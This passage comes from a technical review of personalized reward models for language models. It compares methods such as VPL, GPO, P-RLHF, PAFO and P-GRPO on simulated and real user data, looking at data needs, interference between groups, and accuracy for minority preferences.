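| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |
| Small ranking model with no preference labels from the user | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |

GPO and VPL, which feed a user's choices into a trained network, did better than the methods that fit weights for each user. Cai and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the number of examples. GPO and VPL did better with few examples, and LoRe improved noticeably only with more. But swapping data between users barely changed the scores of any trained method, so the differences between methods reflect how well each learned the task in general, not how quickly it learned about a person. The small ranking model, which reads a profile of the user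 but none of the user's choices, did as well as VPL.

### Ordering the designs

The table below orders the designs by how many judgements a new user must supply before conditioning is likely to help. The figures are rough, and several come from simulations.

| Design | Judgements from a new user | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Group label or stated preference | None | The user supplies information of another kind |
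| Mixture with sharply different groups | Two or three | The 70/30 calculation and simulated users |
| Trained encoder, or past choices as input | One to ten | VRF on PRISM; VPL and GPO gained little or nothing there |
| Reward basis with learned starting weights | About three conversations | MRM on PRISM |
| Reward basis with weights fitted from scratch | About 15 to 50 | PReF with selected questions and simulated users; LoRe on TL;DR |
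| A separate head or learned vector for each user | Probably hundreds, with further training | Weak results for annotators with few labels |
| Separate models | Thousands | The size of single-purpose datasets such as TL;DR |

The two ends of this ranking are fairly certain, because a description requires no choices and a separate reward model has to relearn everything that people have in common. The middle is much less certain. Neither team tested the other's new method, and the gains with real people are too small to show clearly how many choices produced them.

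A design that needs few judgements from new users can need more people in training, because an encoder needs data from many users to learn how choices reveal preferences. In Lee and colleagues' tests, VPL trailed the pooled model by 1.4 points on PRISM, which had 623 known users, and by 3.7 points on TL;DR, which had only 20. LoRe showed the opposite pattern, trailing the pooled model by 0.5 points on PRISM but beating it by 0.6 points on TL;DR, where each new user supplied 50 comparisons instead of ten.

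## Do groups interfere with each other inside a shared model?

Sharing parameters between groups reduces the data needed, but training on one group's judgements can make the model less accurate for another. The severity of this interference depends on which part of the network has to represent the groups' disagreement.

### Opposite labels on the same pair

Suppose answer A is one unit more formal than answer B and the two are otherwise alike. The reward gap for group g is

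w + v_g

where w is a weight on formality that all groups share and v_g is the group's own adjustment. If the group picks A with probability p_g, each training step pushes the gap in proportion to

p_g − σ(w + v_g)

In the 70/30 population, p_g is 0.9 for the larger group and 0.2 for the smaller one. Without group adjustments, these are the pushes on w, weighted by group size:

| Value of w | Push from the larger group | Push from the smaller group | Total |
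|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.28 | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| 0.80 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |

Training stops at 0.80, the pooled answer, because the two groups' pushes cancel, not because either group's choices fit well. A better optimiser wouldn't help. Gradient projection, for example, removes the part of each group's push that opposes the other's. Here the pushes are directly opposed, so projection would remove both and leave w at 0, and the model would predict 50/50 for everyone.

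With group adjustments, only a group's own choices change its v_g. The two values move apart until the gaps reach 2.20 and −1.39, which fit the two groups' choices.

This only works well if the condition strongly affects the score. Suppose the gap is w + c · v_g. With c = 0.1 instead of 1, the gradient on v_g is a tenth as large, and any change in v_g moves the gap a tenth as far. Under plain gradient descent, the group-specific part of the gap therefore changes 100 times more slowly. Meanwhile, w settles near 0.80, and the model behaves like a pooled one. If c is 0, as after posterior collapse, the model continues to behave that way.

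Opposed groups can also help each other. Let d be the difference in formality that the shared network detects between A and B, and let the gap for group g be v_g · d. The push on d is then v_g × (p_g − σ(v_g · d)). If v_g is +1 for the larger group and −1 for the smaller one, the pushes near d = 0 are +0.4 and +0.3 per judgement, so both groups train the network to detect formality even though only one of them likes it.

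### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of shared and separate reward models, with five to eight users in each dataset. Most of the methods used LLaMA-2-7B. The retrieval method shows a language model the user's three most relevant past choices and asks it to predict the next one. The learned vectors are those of P-RLHF. These are the percentages of choices predicted correctly with the smallest and largest training sets:

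| | PersonalLLM, 1,000 samples | PersonalLLM, 100,000 | TL;DR, 1,000 | TL;DR, 35,000 | P-SOUPS, 1,000 | P-SOUPS, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62 | 62 | 65 | 65 | 51 | 51 |
| Retrieval | 50 | 51 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| Pooled | 68 | 74 | 59 | 64 | 50 | 49 |
| User ID written in the prompt | 71 | 72 | 59 | 61 | 51 | 50 |
| VPL | 68 | 74 | 60 | 64 | 57 | 62 |
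| GPO | 72 | 81 | 50 | 59 | 49 | 51 |
| Separate model for each user | 74 | 86 | 56 | 62 | 74 | 80 |
| Learned user vectors | 74 | 88 | 57 | 68 | 55 | 86 |

Separate models were a strong baseline on the two simulated datasets. Learned vectors beat them by two points on PersonalLLM and by six on the other two datasets. So with enough data, training on other people's judgements helped even when those people wanted opposite things.

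With only 1,000 P-SOUPS samples, the order was reversed. Separate models reached 74%, while learned vectors reached 55%, not far above the pooled model. The small linear model suggests that this is because a separate model can fit its user's preference directly, whereas a shared model must also learn what each vector means, and opposed judgements cancel out until it does.

Writing the user ID in the prompt did not work on P-SOUPS, however much data the model had. P-RLHF also supplies the user's identity at the input, but it trains the vectors that represent the user. Dong and colleagues trained the user-ID model with LoRA adapters, which normally leave the embeddings of the ID's tokens fixed. The ID probably had too little influence on the score, as the adjustment does when c is small.

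VPL did better than pooling on P-SOUPS, but on PersonalLLM its accuracy for each of the eight users equals the pooled model's to two decimal places. Posterior collapse could explain this exact match, but so could a copying error in the table.

A different method, GPO, worked best for new users. It predicted 83% of choices with 30 comparisons from each new PersonalLLM user and 85% with 100, the same as separate models trained on the full dataset. The pooled model predicted 74%. Fine-tuning it on the new user's comparisons lowered this to 71–73%, and using the model of the most similar known user gave 73–75%. But GPO did no better than chance for known users on P-SOUPS, so its success may not extend to populations with sharply opposed preferences.

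The comparison covers few people, and each supplied far more data than a typical chatbot user would. On TL;DR, the only dataset with real judgements, separate models did worse than the pooled model at the largest size. Only learned vectors beat the existing reward model, by three points.

### The "personalization tax"

Training on one person's preferences can also damage what a reward model learned earlier. Dong and colleagues call this the "personalization tax". They took a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, a set of tests in which one response is known to be better, and trained it further on each dataset. They report declines of up to 20% in safety and reasoning after training separate models for each user. Their appendix gives these accuracies:

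| | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| P-SOUPS, user ID in the prompt | 70% | 54% | 74% |
| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% |

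Training a separate model for each user doesn't prevent the damage. On P-SOUPS, separate models lost 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, and the 20-point loss in this table is on ordinary chat. But the pooled model, which doesn't personalise anything, lost more (22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning), so the name is misleading. The more likely cause is further training on data that don't cover safety or reasoning, and contradictory labels seem to make the losses worse. A developer could check this by mixing some of the original safety comparisons into each user's training data.

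### Averaging models that disagree

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, tested more directly whether opposed groups need separate reward models. They simulated 40 users in four equal groups, each preferring either elementary or PhD-level answers and either humorous or serious ones.

The researchers compared three starting points for personal fine-tuning: a pooled model, a separate model for each true group, and a model trained by federated averaging. In federated averaging, a server repeatedly sends a model to a few users, each user's device trains it on that user's data, and the server averages the results. All three starting points used a language model with half a billion parameters and small adapters.

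| Starting point | Accuracy before personal fine-tuning | Accuracy after 10 steps | Average reward gap on pairs it first got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 50.45% | 52.15% | −15.77 |
| Separate model for each group | 92.20% | 91.45% | −12.39 |
| Federated average | 50.40% | 93.45% | −2.34 |

The averaged model began at chance and overtook the separate models after ten steps. Kim and colleagues argue that every user's device learns to detect the style difference, and that averaging preserves this ability but largely cancels the users' opposed preferences for one style or the other. The averaged model has small reward gaps as a result, which a few steps of personal training can reverse.

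The pooled model was also trained on opposed preferences, but its gaps were much larger. In the linear example, pooling equal and opposite groups would bring the gap to zero. Here, only one user labelled each pair, so no pair had opposite labels and the pooled network could memorise individual answers. That may be why it became confident but not accurate.

Unequal groups weakened the effect. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 users, the averaged model strongly favored the majority's preferences, and its average gap on wrong predictions grew to −27.02. Accuracy was only about 62% after ten steps of personal training. Sampling users evenly from the four groups during shared training raised it to 92.35%. Extending shared training from 200 to 400 rounds, without balanced sampling, helped almost as much, raising accuracy to 90.55%.

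Kim and colleagues also used 34 real TL;DR annotators. Their own method, FedGD, first discovers groups by training several models and assigning each user to the one that best predicts their choices. It then trains a single model with balanced sampling from those groups. After 240 steps of personal training, these were the accuracies with two base models:

| | Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
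|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's own data only | 54.6% | 67.7% |
| Pooled, then personal training | 61.0% | 66.4% |
| Separate models for discovered groups, then personal training | 57.1% | – |
| Federated average, then personal training | 63.0% | 71.5% |
| FedGD, then personal training | 64.4% | 72.4% |

Sharing a model clearly beat training separate ones here. The advantage of balanced sampling is within the margin of error, since each annotator had only 50 test comparisons and the main results come from a single run. Little of the gain came from personal training. With Gemma, FedGD was already right 70.3% of the time before any personal training. TL;DR annotators mostly agree with one another, so these results are better evidence that sharing saves data than that it resolves conflict.

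### Sharing half of an adapter

Users can also share part of a LoRA adapter, BA, rather than all or none of it. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), all users share B, but each has their own A. B determines the directions in which the adapter can change the layer's output, and each user's A determines how far the output moves in each direction for a given input.

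For 1,000 users and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, separate rank-8 adapters need about 65.5 million parameters. Sharing one B across all users reduces this to 32.8 million. The saving can't exceed half, because each user still has a full A with 32,768 entries, far more than the handful of weights in a reward basis.

Liu and colleagues derived an error bound for the shared model. The estimation error falls as more users contribute to B, but the bound includes a bias that more comparisons can't remove. This bias depends on how much of the users' ideal adapters lies outside the shared directions. Another term measures this mismatch for each individual, so the bound is weakest for people whose preferences fit the shared directions badly. On TL;DR, the method predicted 74.65% of choices with Llama-3 8B, 1.4 points more than the best earlier method, and 66.93% with the older GPT-J, a gain of 0.8 points.

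### Evidence from annotator modelling

Researchers who predict how individual annotators label a text have compared shared and separate parts for longer. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' network with 18 heads, for instance, beat 18 separate models. Heinisch, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), in *Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation*, compared five designs on whether arguments were concrete and whether their conclusions were valid and novel. Each dataset had five annotators. In the table, a score of 100 would be perfect:

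| | Concreteness | Validity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, majority labels | 53.8 | 47.6 | 43.5 |
| Shared network, separate heads | 50.8 | 53.8 | 47.0 |
| Shared network, annotator vectors | 57.8 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| Separate networks, shared final layers and annotator vectors | 57.8 | 62.1 | 57.0 |
| Fully separate models | 54.6 | 44.0 | 41.8 |

Fully separate models did worst on validity and novelty, where one annotator had only about 85 training labels. On concreteness, every annotator had labelled all 788 training texts, and the differences were smaller.

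The shared network with annotator vectors had the best average score but failed to capture much of the disagreement it was built to represent. It gave all five annotators nearly the same label for each text. For example, the human annotators rated the concreteness of one short complaint about a bike lane blocked by cars as 0, 2, 1, 1 and 2. The shared network predicted 1 for all of them, as did the majority model, while the version with separate networks predicted 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2.

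Whether separate heads beat a majority-label model can also depend on how the scores are averaged. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) found that a network with a separate head for each annotator beat a majority-label model on three datasets when every label counted equally, but did worse on all three when every annotator counted equally. On offensive tweets, it scored 74.2 against 72.0 by the first measure and 61.9 against 66.8 by the second. Heads for annotators with few labels had too little training data, and the effect could easily be mistaken for interference. A shared classifier with a vector for each annotator scored higher than the majority-label model by both measures.

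In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate how four annotators labelled pairs of sentences and explained their decisions. They compared a single shared adapter, which received the annotator's ID, with a separate adapter for each annotator. They measured imitation with a classifier that estimated the probability that a group of outputs came from the intended annotator, with 0.25 expected by chance.

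| Task and base model | Label accuracy, shared | Label accuracy, independent | Recognisability, shared | Recognisability, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Qwen3 4B | 63.2% | 63.7% | 0.312 | 0.845 |
| Inference, Llama 3.2 3B | 57.5% | 51.2% | 0.256 | 0.909 |
| Paraphrase, Qwen3 4B | 44.3% | 45.0% | 0.800 | 0.929 |
| Paraphrase, Llama 3.2 3B | 38.5% | 45.0% | 0.305 | 0.963 |

The shared adapter usually lost the annotators' individual styles, even though it trained on four times as much data. It preserved more of those styles in one of the paraphrase tests, where the annotators differed more. Neither design had consistently higher label accuracy, and with 100 test items per task, the larger differences only slightly exceed the margin of error.

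A more recent design gives groups their own parts but keeps some parts shared. *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) presents a model that predicts whether members of a demographic group would consider a post toxic. Each annotator group and each group targeted by a post has its own vector and output head. A judgement updates only the parts for the annotator's group and the targeted group, plus any parts they share with other groups. On one hate-speech dataset, this model scored 0.65 out of 1, compared with 0.55 for a model that received the annotator's group as text.

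This fits the finding that a condition needs a direct route to the output, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that route. Training the text-based model also updated the whole language encoder, so it had 67 million trainable parameters, compared with 0.6 million for the other model. Gupta and colleagues didn't compare their design with fully separate models, so the experiment can't show whether the remaining shared parts cause interference.

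### What carries over to reward models

Annotators who label single texts can differ only in their thresholds. One person may call more posts toxic than another, although both would rank the posts in the same order. A reward model doesn't need to learn such differences, because they cancel out when two texts are compared.

The same cancellation would occur in Mokhberian and colleagues' design, which adds the annotator's vector to the text's embedding and applies one linear layer to the sum. Used as a reward model, it would raise or lower all of an annotator's scores by the same amount, so it would rank responses the same way for everyone, as a pooled model does. In Gupta and colleagues' design, the added vectors would cancel too, so the group-specific heads would have to represent all the disagreement. Similar designs may therefore improve less on comparison data than they did on toxicity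 detection.

Imitating someone's explanations, by contrast, requires more than predicting reward scores, because the imitation must match the person's length, phrasing and reasoning as well as their decision. The large losses in recognisability from a shared adapter therefore do not necessarily mean that a reward model would mispredict choices. The results on scarce data are more likely to apply to reward models, because a head or model trained on too few examples will do badly on either task.

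### When sharing helps and when it harms

Sharing a reward model helps most when each person supplies few judgements and people's choices depend on the same features, even if they want opposite things. The condition must then have a direct, trainable effect on the score, as with learned user vectors or per-user weights on a set of basis reward functions, and an ID written in the prompt is a poor substitute for these.

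Sharing a model most clearly harms a group when the shared part learns the majority's answer before the condition has much effect. This is more likely when the training set is small and disagreement is strong, when groups differ in size, and when training is short. Balanced sampling is worth trying before separate adapters, because the model still benefits from everyone's data. If the shared model still does worse for a group than a model trained only on that group's judgements, a separate adapter serves the group better, provided there is enough data to train one.

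## Does a conditioned model represent minority preferences?

A conditioned reward model can fail people with minority preferences in two ways. It may lack capacity, meaning that no setting of its parameters would score responses the way those people would. For example, a reward basis that covers only formality and length can't represent someone who cares about sources. Or the right setting may exist, but training fails to find it. A larger basis or an extra head adds capacity, but a learning failure usually calls for different data or a different training loss.

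A reward model with spare capacity doesn't necessarily use it to learn unusual preferences. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained pooled reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM, and did the same with part of Community Alignment. They measured how much more probability the models gave to a person's choice when that comparison was in the training data. The increase was larger for clear-cut choices, so the models used capacity to become more confident about easy cases instead of memorising controversial ones. On PRISM, the training loss used the size of the rating gap, which may explain part of this, but the pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss didn't use it.

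### What an average hides

Suppose a model correctly predicts 90% of choices for the 85% of users in the majority and 50% for the 15% in the minority. Its average accuracy is 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 = 84%, which looks respectable even though the model does no better than chance for the minority. A developer who compares averages would also prefer a change that adds one percentage point for the majority to one that adds five for the minority, because the first raises the average by 0.85 points and the second by 0.75.

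Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, therefore measured the two groups separately. They simulated 100 PersonalLLM users, each with 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing. A user's support rate is the share of other users who would make the same choices, and the 15 users with the lowest rates formed the minority. A second dataset, DSP, had 500 simulated users who each wanted answers in one of five styles. The academic and business styles together accounted for 85% of users, and the other three styles accounted for 5% each.

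These are the percentages of choices each method predicted correctly. Reweighting and regularisation are modified versions of P-RLHF, which learns a vector for each user. PAFO (Pareto Fairness Optimization) is the new method.

| | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | PersonalLLM, all | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.67 | 87.88 | 83.20 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
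| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 81.25 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 80.60 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 86.45 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Regularisation | 71.33 | 90.06 | 87.25 | 69.13 | 78.98 |
| Reweighting | 73.33 | 90.12 | 87.60 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 88.65 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

VPL and GPO both infer preferences from a user's past choices, yet on PersonalLLM both were less accurate for the minority than the pooled model was. GPO's minority accuracy was 34%, which is 22.67 points lower than the pooled model's and below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its average accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than the pooled model's.

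Accuracy also depended on support within the two groups. For each model, Zhao, Ni and colleagues fitted a line relating users' accuracy to their support rates. The pooled model's line predicts accuracy 31 points lower for a user with 50% support than for one with 90%. The difference is 21 points for P-RLHF and 17 for PAFO.

PersonalLLM simulates each user by putting almost all the weight on one of ten existing reward models, so about ten users share each taste. The 15 minority users are therefore less eccentric than they sound, and probably follow the one or two reward models that disagree most with the others. Real minority preferences would be harder to learn, because the simulated users are perfectly consistent and each test pair contains a user's highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

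### Specialists and a student

PAFO first trains models that specialise in each group, then trains a single model to imitate them:

1. Train a model on everyone's comparisons. Because the majority dominates these data, this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Continue training a copy on each minority group's comparisons to produce a specialist for that group.
3. For every training comparison, use the specialist for that user's group to score both responses. Its reward gap, m_T, becomes the target.
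4. Start a final model, the student, from a minority specialist and train it on all the comparisons.

With m_S as the student's own reward gap, the loss in the last step is

α × (Bradley–Terry loss) + (1 − α) × CE(σ(m_T), σ(m_S))

where CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student gives the same probability as the specialist. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs in this way is called distillation. The second term pushes the student's gap in proportion to σ(m_T) − σ(m_S). If the specialist gives a response an 80% chance and the student gives it 50%, the push is 0.3, and it falls to zero once they agree. Groups whose predictions lag behind their specialist's therefore have more influence.

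Zhao, Ni and colleagues argue that these pushes approximate a direction that improves the model for every group at once. Their proof assumes that the specialist always gives the right answer at least as much probability as the student. This assumption must fail on some pairs, because PAFO's student was more accurate for the majority (91.06%) than the majority's specialist (89.29%).

The student receives the user's learned vector and some past choices but no group label, so the developer needs the labels only during training. Using the student still requires knowing who the user is. All the test users were also in the training data, so the results don't show how PAFO would perform for a new user who has no learned vector.

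### What the single model gives up

Zhao, Ni and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately:

| | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on everyone | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |
| Distillation from the model trained on everyone | 71.33 | 90.29 | 69.60 | 78.85 |
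| Minority specialist, then ordinary training | 73.67 | 89.53 | 67.40 | 77.84 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

The minority specialist reached 86.67% accuracy on the PersonalLLM minority, while the model trained on everyone reached 70.33%. The two models have the same architecture, so the network had the capacity to represent those preferences, and the lower score was a failure of learning. It is less clear whether one set of parameters could serve both groups that well, since the specialist's accuracy for the majority fell to 74.47%.

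PAFO closes less than a third of the gap in minority accuracy between the general model and the specialist. Using this single model for everyone leaves minority accuracy 11.67 points below the specialist's. If the developer knew each user's group, they could run the specialist for the minority and the general model for everyone else. Average accuracy would then be 88.9%, compared with 88.7% for PAFO, so the average barely reflects the minority's loss.

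PAFO's advantage over simpler methods is uncertain. PersonalLLM has only 300 minority test choices, and PAFO got 225 right, five more than reweighting. On DSP, with 1,500 minority test choices, PAFO's lead over P-RLHF is more convincing, but reweighting is again within two points of PAFO.

### Giving the minority more weight

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each minority comparison by a number above 1. In a pooled model, this can only move error from one group to another. In the 70/30 example, the larger group picks A 90% of the time, which gives A a lead of 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.56. The smaller group picks B 80% of the time, which gives B a lead of only 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18. The pooled model therefore favours A until each comparison from the smaller group counts more than 0.56 / 0.18 ≈ 3.1 times as much as one from the larger group. Above that weight it favours B, which is wrong for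 the larger group. In a conditioned model, the extra weight can instead help the model learn to represent the minority's preferences, and its predictions for the majority needn't get worse.

Compared with P-RLHF, reweighting improved results on PersonalLLM by 3 points for the minority and 0.8 for the majority. On DSP, the minority gained 3.1 points but the majority lost 2.

However, Zhao, Ni and colleagues tried only weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. A weight of 1.3 raises the minority's share of the total from 15% to 18.7%, while equal shares would require a weight of 5.7. The balanced sampling that worked well for Kim and colleagues' simulated users was equivalent to a weight of 3. The comparison therefore doesn't show that PAFO's extra models are better than a larger weight.

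### Constraining the reward model

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, set a limit on the differences between groups and let training find the weights. For group i, let q_i be the average probability that the model gives to the responses its members chose. The simplest constraint, demographic parity, requires each q_i to be close to that of a reference group. Training minimises

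prediction loss + Σ_i λ_i × (amount by which group i exceeds the limit)

and raises the penalty λ_i while group i remains over the limit. Another version applies the same limit separately within each category of an attribute that may legitimately affect the answer, such as age.

Parity alone doesn't guarantee good predictions, since a model that predicts 50/50 for everyone satisfies it perfectly. Only the prediction loss discourages that solution.

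A third version, equalised odds, can miss the problem altogether. Choi and colleagues define it as a constraint that compares the model's confidence across groups, separately for choices it got right and choices it got wrong. A model that always gives its favoured response an 80% chance satisfies equalised odds even if it is right about 90% of the majority's choices and 50% of the minority's. Demographic parity would detect the difference, because the two groups' q values would be 0.74 and 0.50.

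Their guarantee for new data is also weakest when the smallest group has little data, which is when it matters most. The guarantee includes an error term proportional to 1/√n, where n is the size of the smallest group, so the term is ten times as large if that group has a hundredth as much data.

Choi and colleagues trained models on PRISM using demographic groups, then tested whether the models relied on stereotypes. On ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, the bias score of the small language model Gemma-2-2B fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with a demographic parity constraint, while accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. These changes are measured against the original language model, so some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM rather than from the constraint. They also report smaller gaps between groups, but don't report how accurately the models predict each group's choices.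 The results support using the method to reduce stereotyping, but don't show whether it helps people with minority preferences.

### Correcting the policy

A developer can also intervene later, when the reward model trains the policy. MaxMin-RLHF does this by training for the worst-off group. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, instead change how training scales the rewards. They start from GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt. Each answer's advantage is

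(reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. GRPO takes the mean and standard deviation from the answers to that prompt. The new method, P-GRPO, takes them from all past rewards for users in the same preference cluster.

P-GRPO mainly changes how strongly the differences between answers count for each prompt. Suppose answers for minority users usually earn a reward of about 0.3 and answers for majority users about 0.8. P-GRPO gives an answer for a minority user that earns 0.4 a positive advantage. But GRPO already avoids comparing that answer with the majority's, because in the paper's formula for GRPO, all the answers in a batch are for the same user.

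P-GRPO also can't correct a reward model that has someone's preferences backwards, because subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number never changes the order of a user's rewards. If the reward model scores A above B for someone who prefers B, P-GRPO still favours A.

The main test didn't use a learned reward model. A language model had to pick the film a user watched next, and it earned most of its reward for being right:

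| | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, scaled separately for each cluster in a batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

VPL again improved the average while serving some users much worse than others. P-GRPO raised accuracy by 3.8 points but barely narrowed the gap between users. In another test in the same paper, with the same model and dataset, it gained only 2 points. The gain disappeared when Wang, Peters and colleagues assigned users to clusters at random, so the method depends on finding meaningful groups first.

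### A rare preference or a mistake?

Giving more weight to rare preferences can also give more weight to mistakes. Suppose everyone accidentally picks the response they don't want 5% of the time. If 30% of people want response B, 89% of the choices for B are genuine. If 5% of people want B, half are, and if 1% do, 16% are. Multiplying the weight of every choice for B leaves these proportions unchanged, so a larger share of the extra weight goes to mistakes when the preference is rarer.

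Real choices are probably noisier than this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. If all the pairs were equally clear, that rate would mean people picked their usual favourite about 80% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency in one dataset varied continuously between annotators, with no separate cluster of bad ones, so removing a few careless people wouldn't solve the problem.

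This noise makes it hard to tell whether models neglect real minorities. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets of individual people's text ratings. Predictions were significantly worse for annotators who disagreed more with others, but not for those who gave fewer ratings. Neglect of minority views would explain the worse predictions, but so would carelessness, because careless annotators also disagree with others and no model can predict them well.

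*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no loss of accuracy for small groups on the PRISM dataset. The model writes a description of the user before scoring responses, and the paper groups users by these descriptions. Accuracy was 65.2% with each group weighted equally and 65.3% with each choice weighted equally. However, grouping users by description doesn't necessarily separate people with minority preferences from everyone else.

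Oh and colleagues also trained their country models with a weighting that emphasises strong disagreements with the global model instead of playing them down. If the global model scores the rejected response higher by g, the comparison gets a weight of e^g, which is about 4 for a gap of 1.4 and about 500 for a gap of 6.25. With the OpenAssistant model, this raised accuracy on disagreements from 27.4% with equal weights to 46.7%, but lowered overall accuracy from 62.1% to 56.6%. These averages imply that accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from about 87% to 64%. With Tülu 3, overall accuracy fell by only about one point. Upweighting disagreements can therefore teach a model more of a country's unusual choices, but it is unclear from these results how many of those choices were mistakes.

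Training for whichever group has the highest loss has a similar weakness, because noise also raises the loss. In a simulation from *Focus on the Common Good* (2021), two large groups had 450 examples each and a small one had 100. After the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in one large group, this kind of training used only that group and ignored the small one. Methods that search for groups without group labels can make the same error with individual examples, as *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) points out.

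A small set of trusted labels can help. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) presents a method that uses such a set, with known groups, to learn a weight for each training example. The method gave almost all mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero, and gave most correctly labelled ones more weight than majority examples. It was tested on classification tasks, where a researcher can check the labels. Only the person who made a choice can confirm a preference, so to get trusted preference labels, a developer would have to ask some people the same questions twice.

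Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, take the opposite approach and give less weight to any choice that looks like a minority one, whether it is an error or an unusual taste. In their experiments on image generators, flipping 20% of the training labels removed about half of the improvement from preference training. But random flips don't represent anyone's taste, so this doesn't show what is lost by suppressing real minority preferences. When they asked 25 people about one pair of images, seven disagreed with the majority, which is too many to dismiss as noise.

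Giving weight to people who disagree consistently is safer than giving weight to individual choices that look unusual. Someone who prefers A but accidentally picks B 20% of the time would pick B in at least eight of ten comparisons only about once in 13,000 cases, so a person who picks B that often almost certainly prefers it. Checking for this consistency requires user IDs and several comparisons that test the same preference, which PRISM rarely provides.

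## Do the gains hold up with real people?

Most of the large gains from conditioning a reward model were measured on simulated users. For example, Lee and colleagues' reward-basis method beat a pooled model by 4.6 percentage points for new simulated users in PersonalLLM, but by only 1.4 points for new human participants in PRISM.

One reason is that simulated users rarely contradict themselves. In the 70/30 example, knowing someone's group raises accuracy by 18 points, from 69% to 87%. If the larger group always picked A and the smaller group always picked B, the gain would be 30 points, from 70% to 100%. A single choice would also identify a person's group.

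A simulation can also generate preferences with the same formula that the tested model uses. PersonalLLM simulates each user as a weighted sum of reward models, and LoRe, the reward basis from Bose and colleagues, fits a weighted sum with the same restrictions on the weights. A high score on PersonalLLM shows that LoRe can recover this structure when it exists, but is not evidence that real preferences have it.

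### Separating shared and personal weights

Eldagla and colleagues tested directly how much the personal part of a reward basis contributes with real people. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights in two:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Everyone shares the population weights w̄, and δ_u is user u's deviation from them. The reward is then

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

where e(x, y) is the response's embedding and V contains the basis functions. Suppose two basis functions measure formality and length, and w̄ is (1, 0.5). A user with a deviation of (0, −0.8) has weights of (1, −0.3), so they like formality as much as everyone else but prefer short answers. Training learns V, w̄ and every δ_u together, with separate penalties on the size of the population and personal parts.

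Setting every δ_u to zero turns the trained model into a pooled one and leaves everything else unchanged. This is a cleaner test than training a second, pooled model, which might differ in other ways.

For the main experiment, Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 Community Alignment annotators who had each judged at least 50 pairs in English. The median annotator had judged 225 pairs, more than ten times as many as the median PRISM participant. They took the embeddings from a frozen public reward model with eight billion parameters. They held out whole conversation turns, so pairs from the same turn could not appear in both the training and test data.

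The public reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices. The new method predicted about 67%, but the gain came entirely from the population weights. Removing the personal weights changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or less than a tenth of a percentage point.

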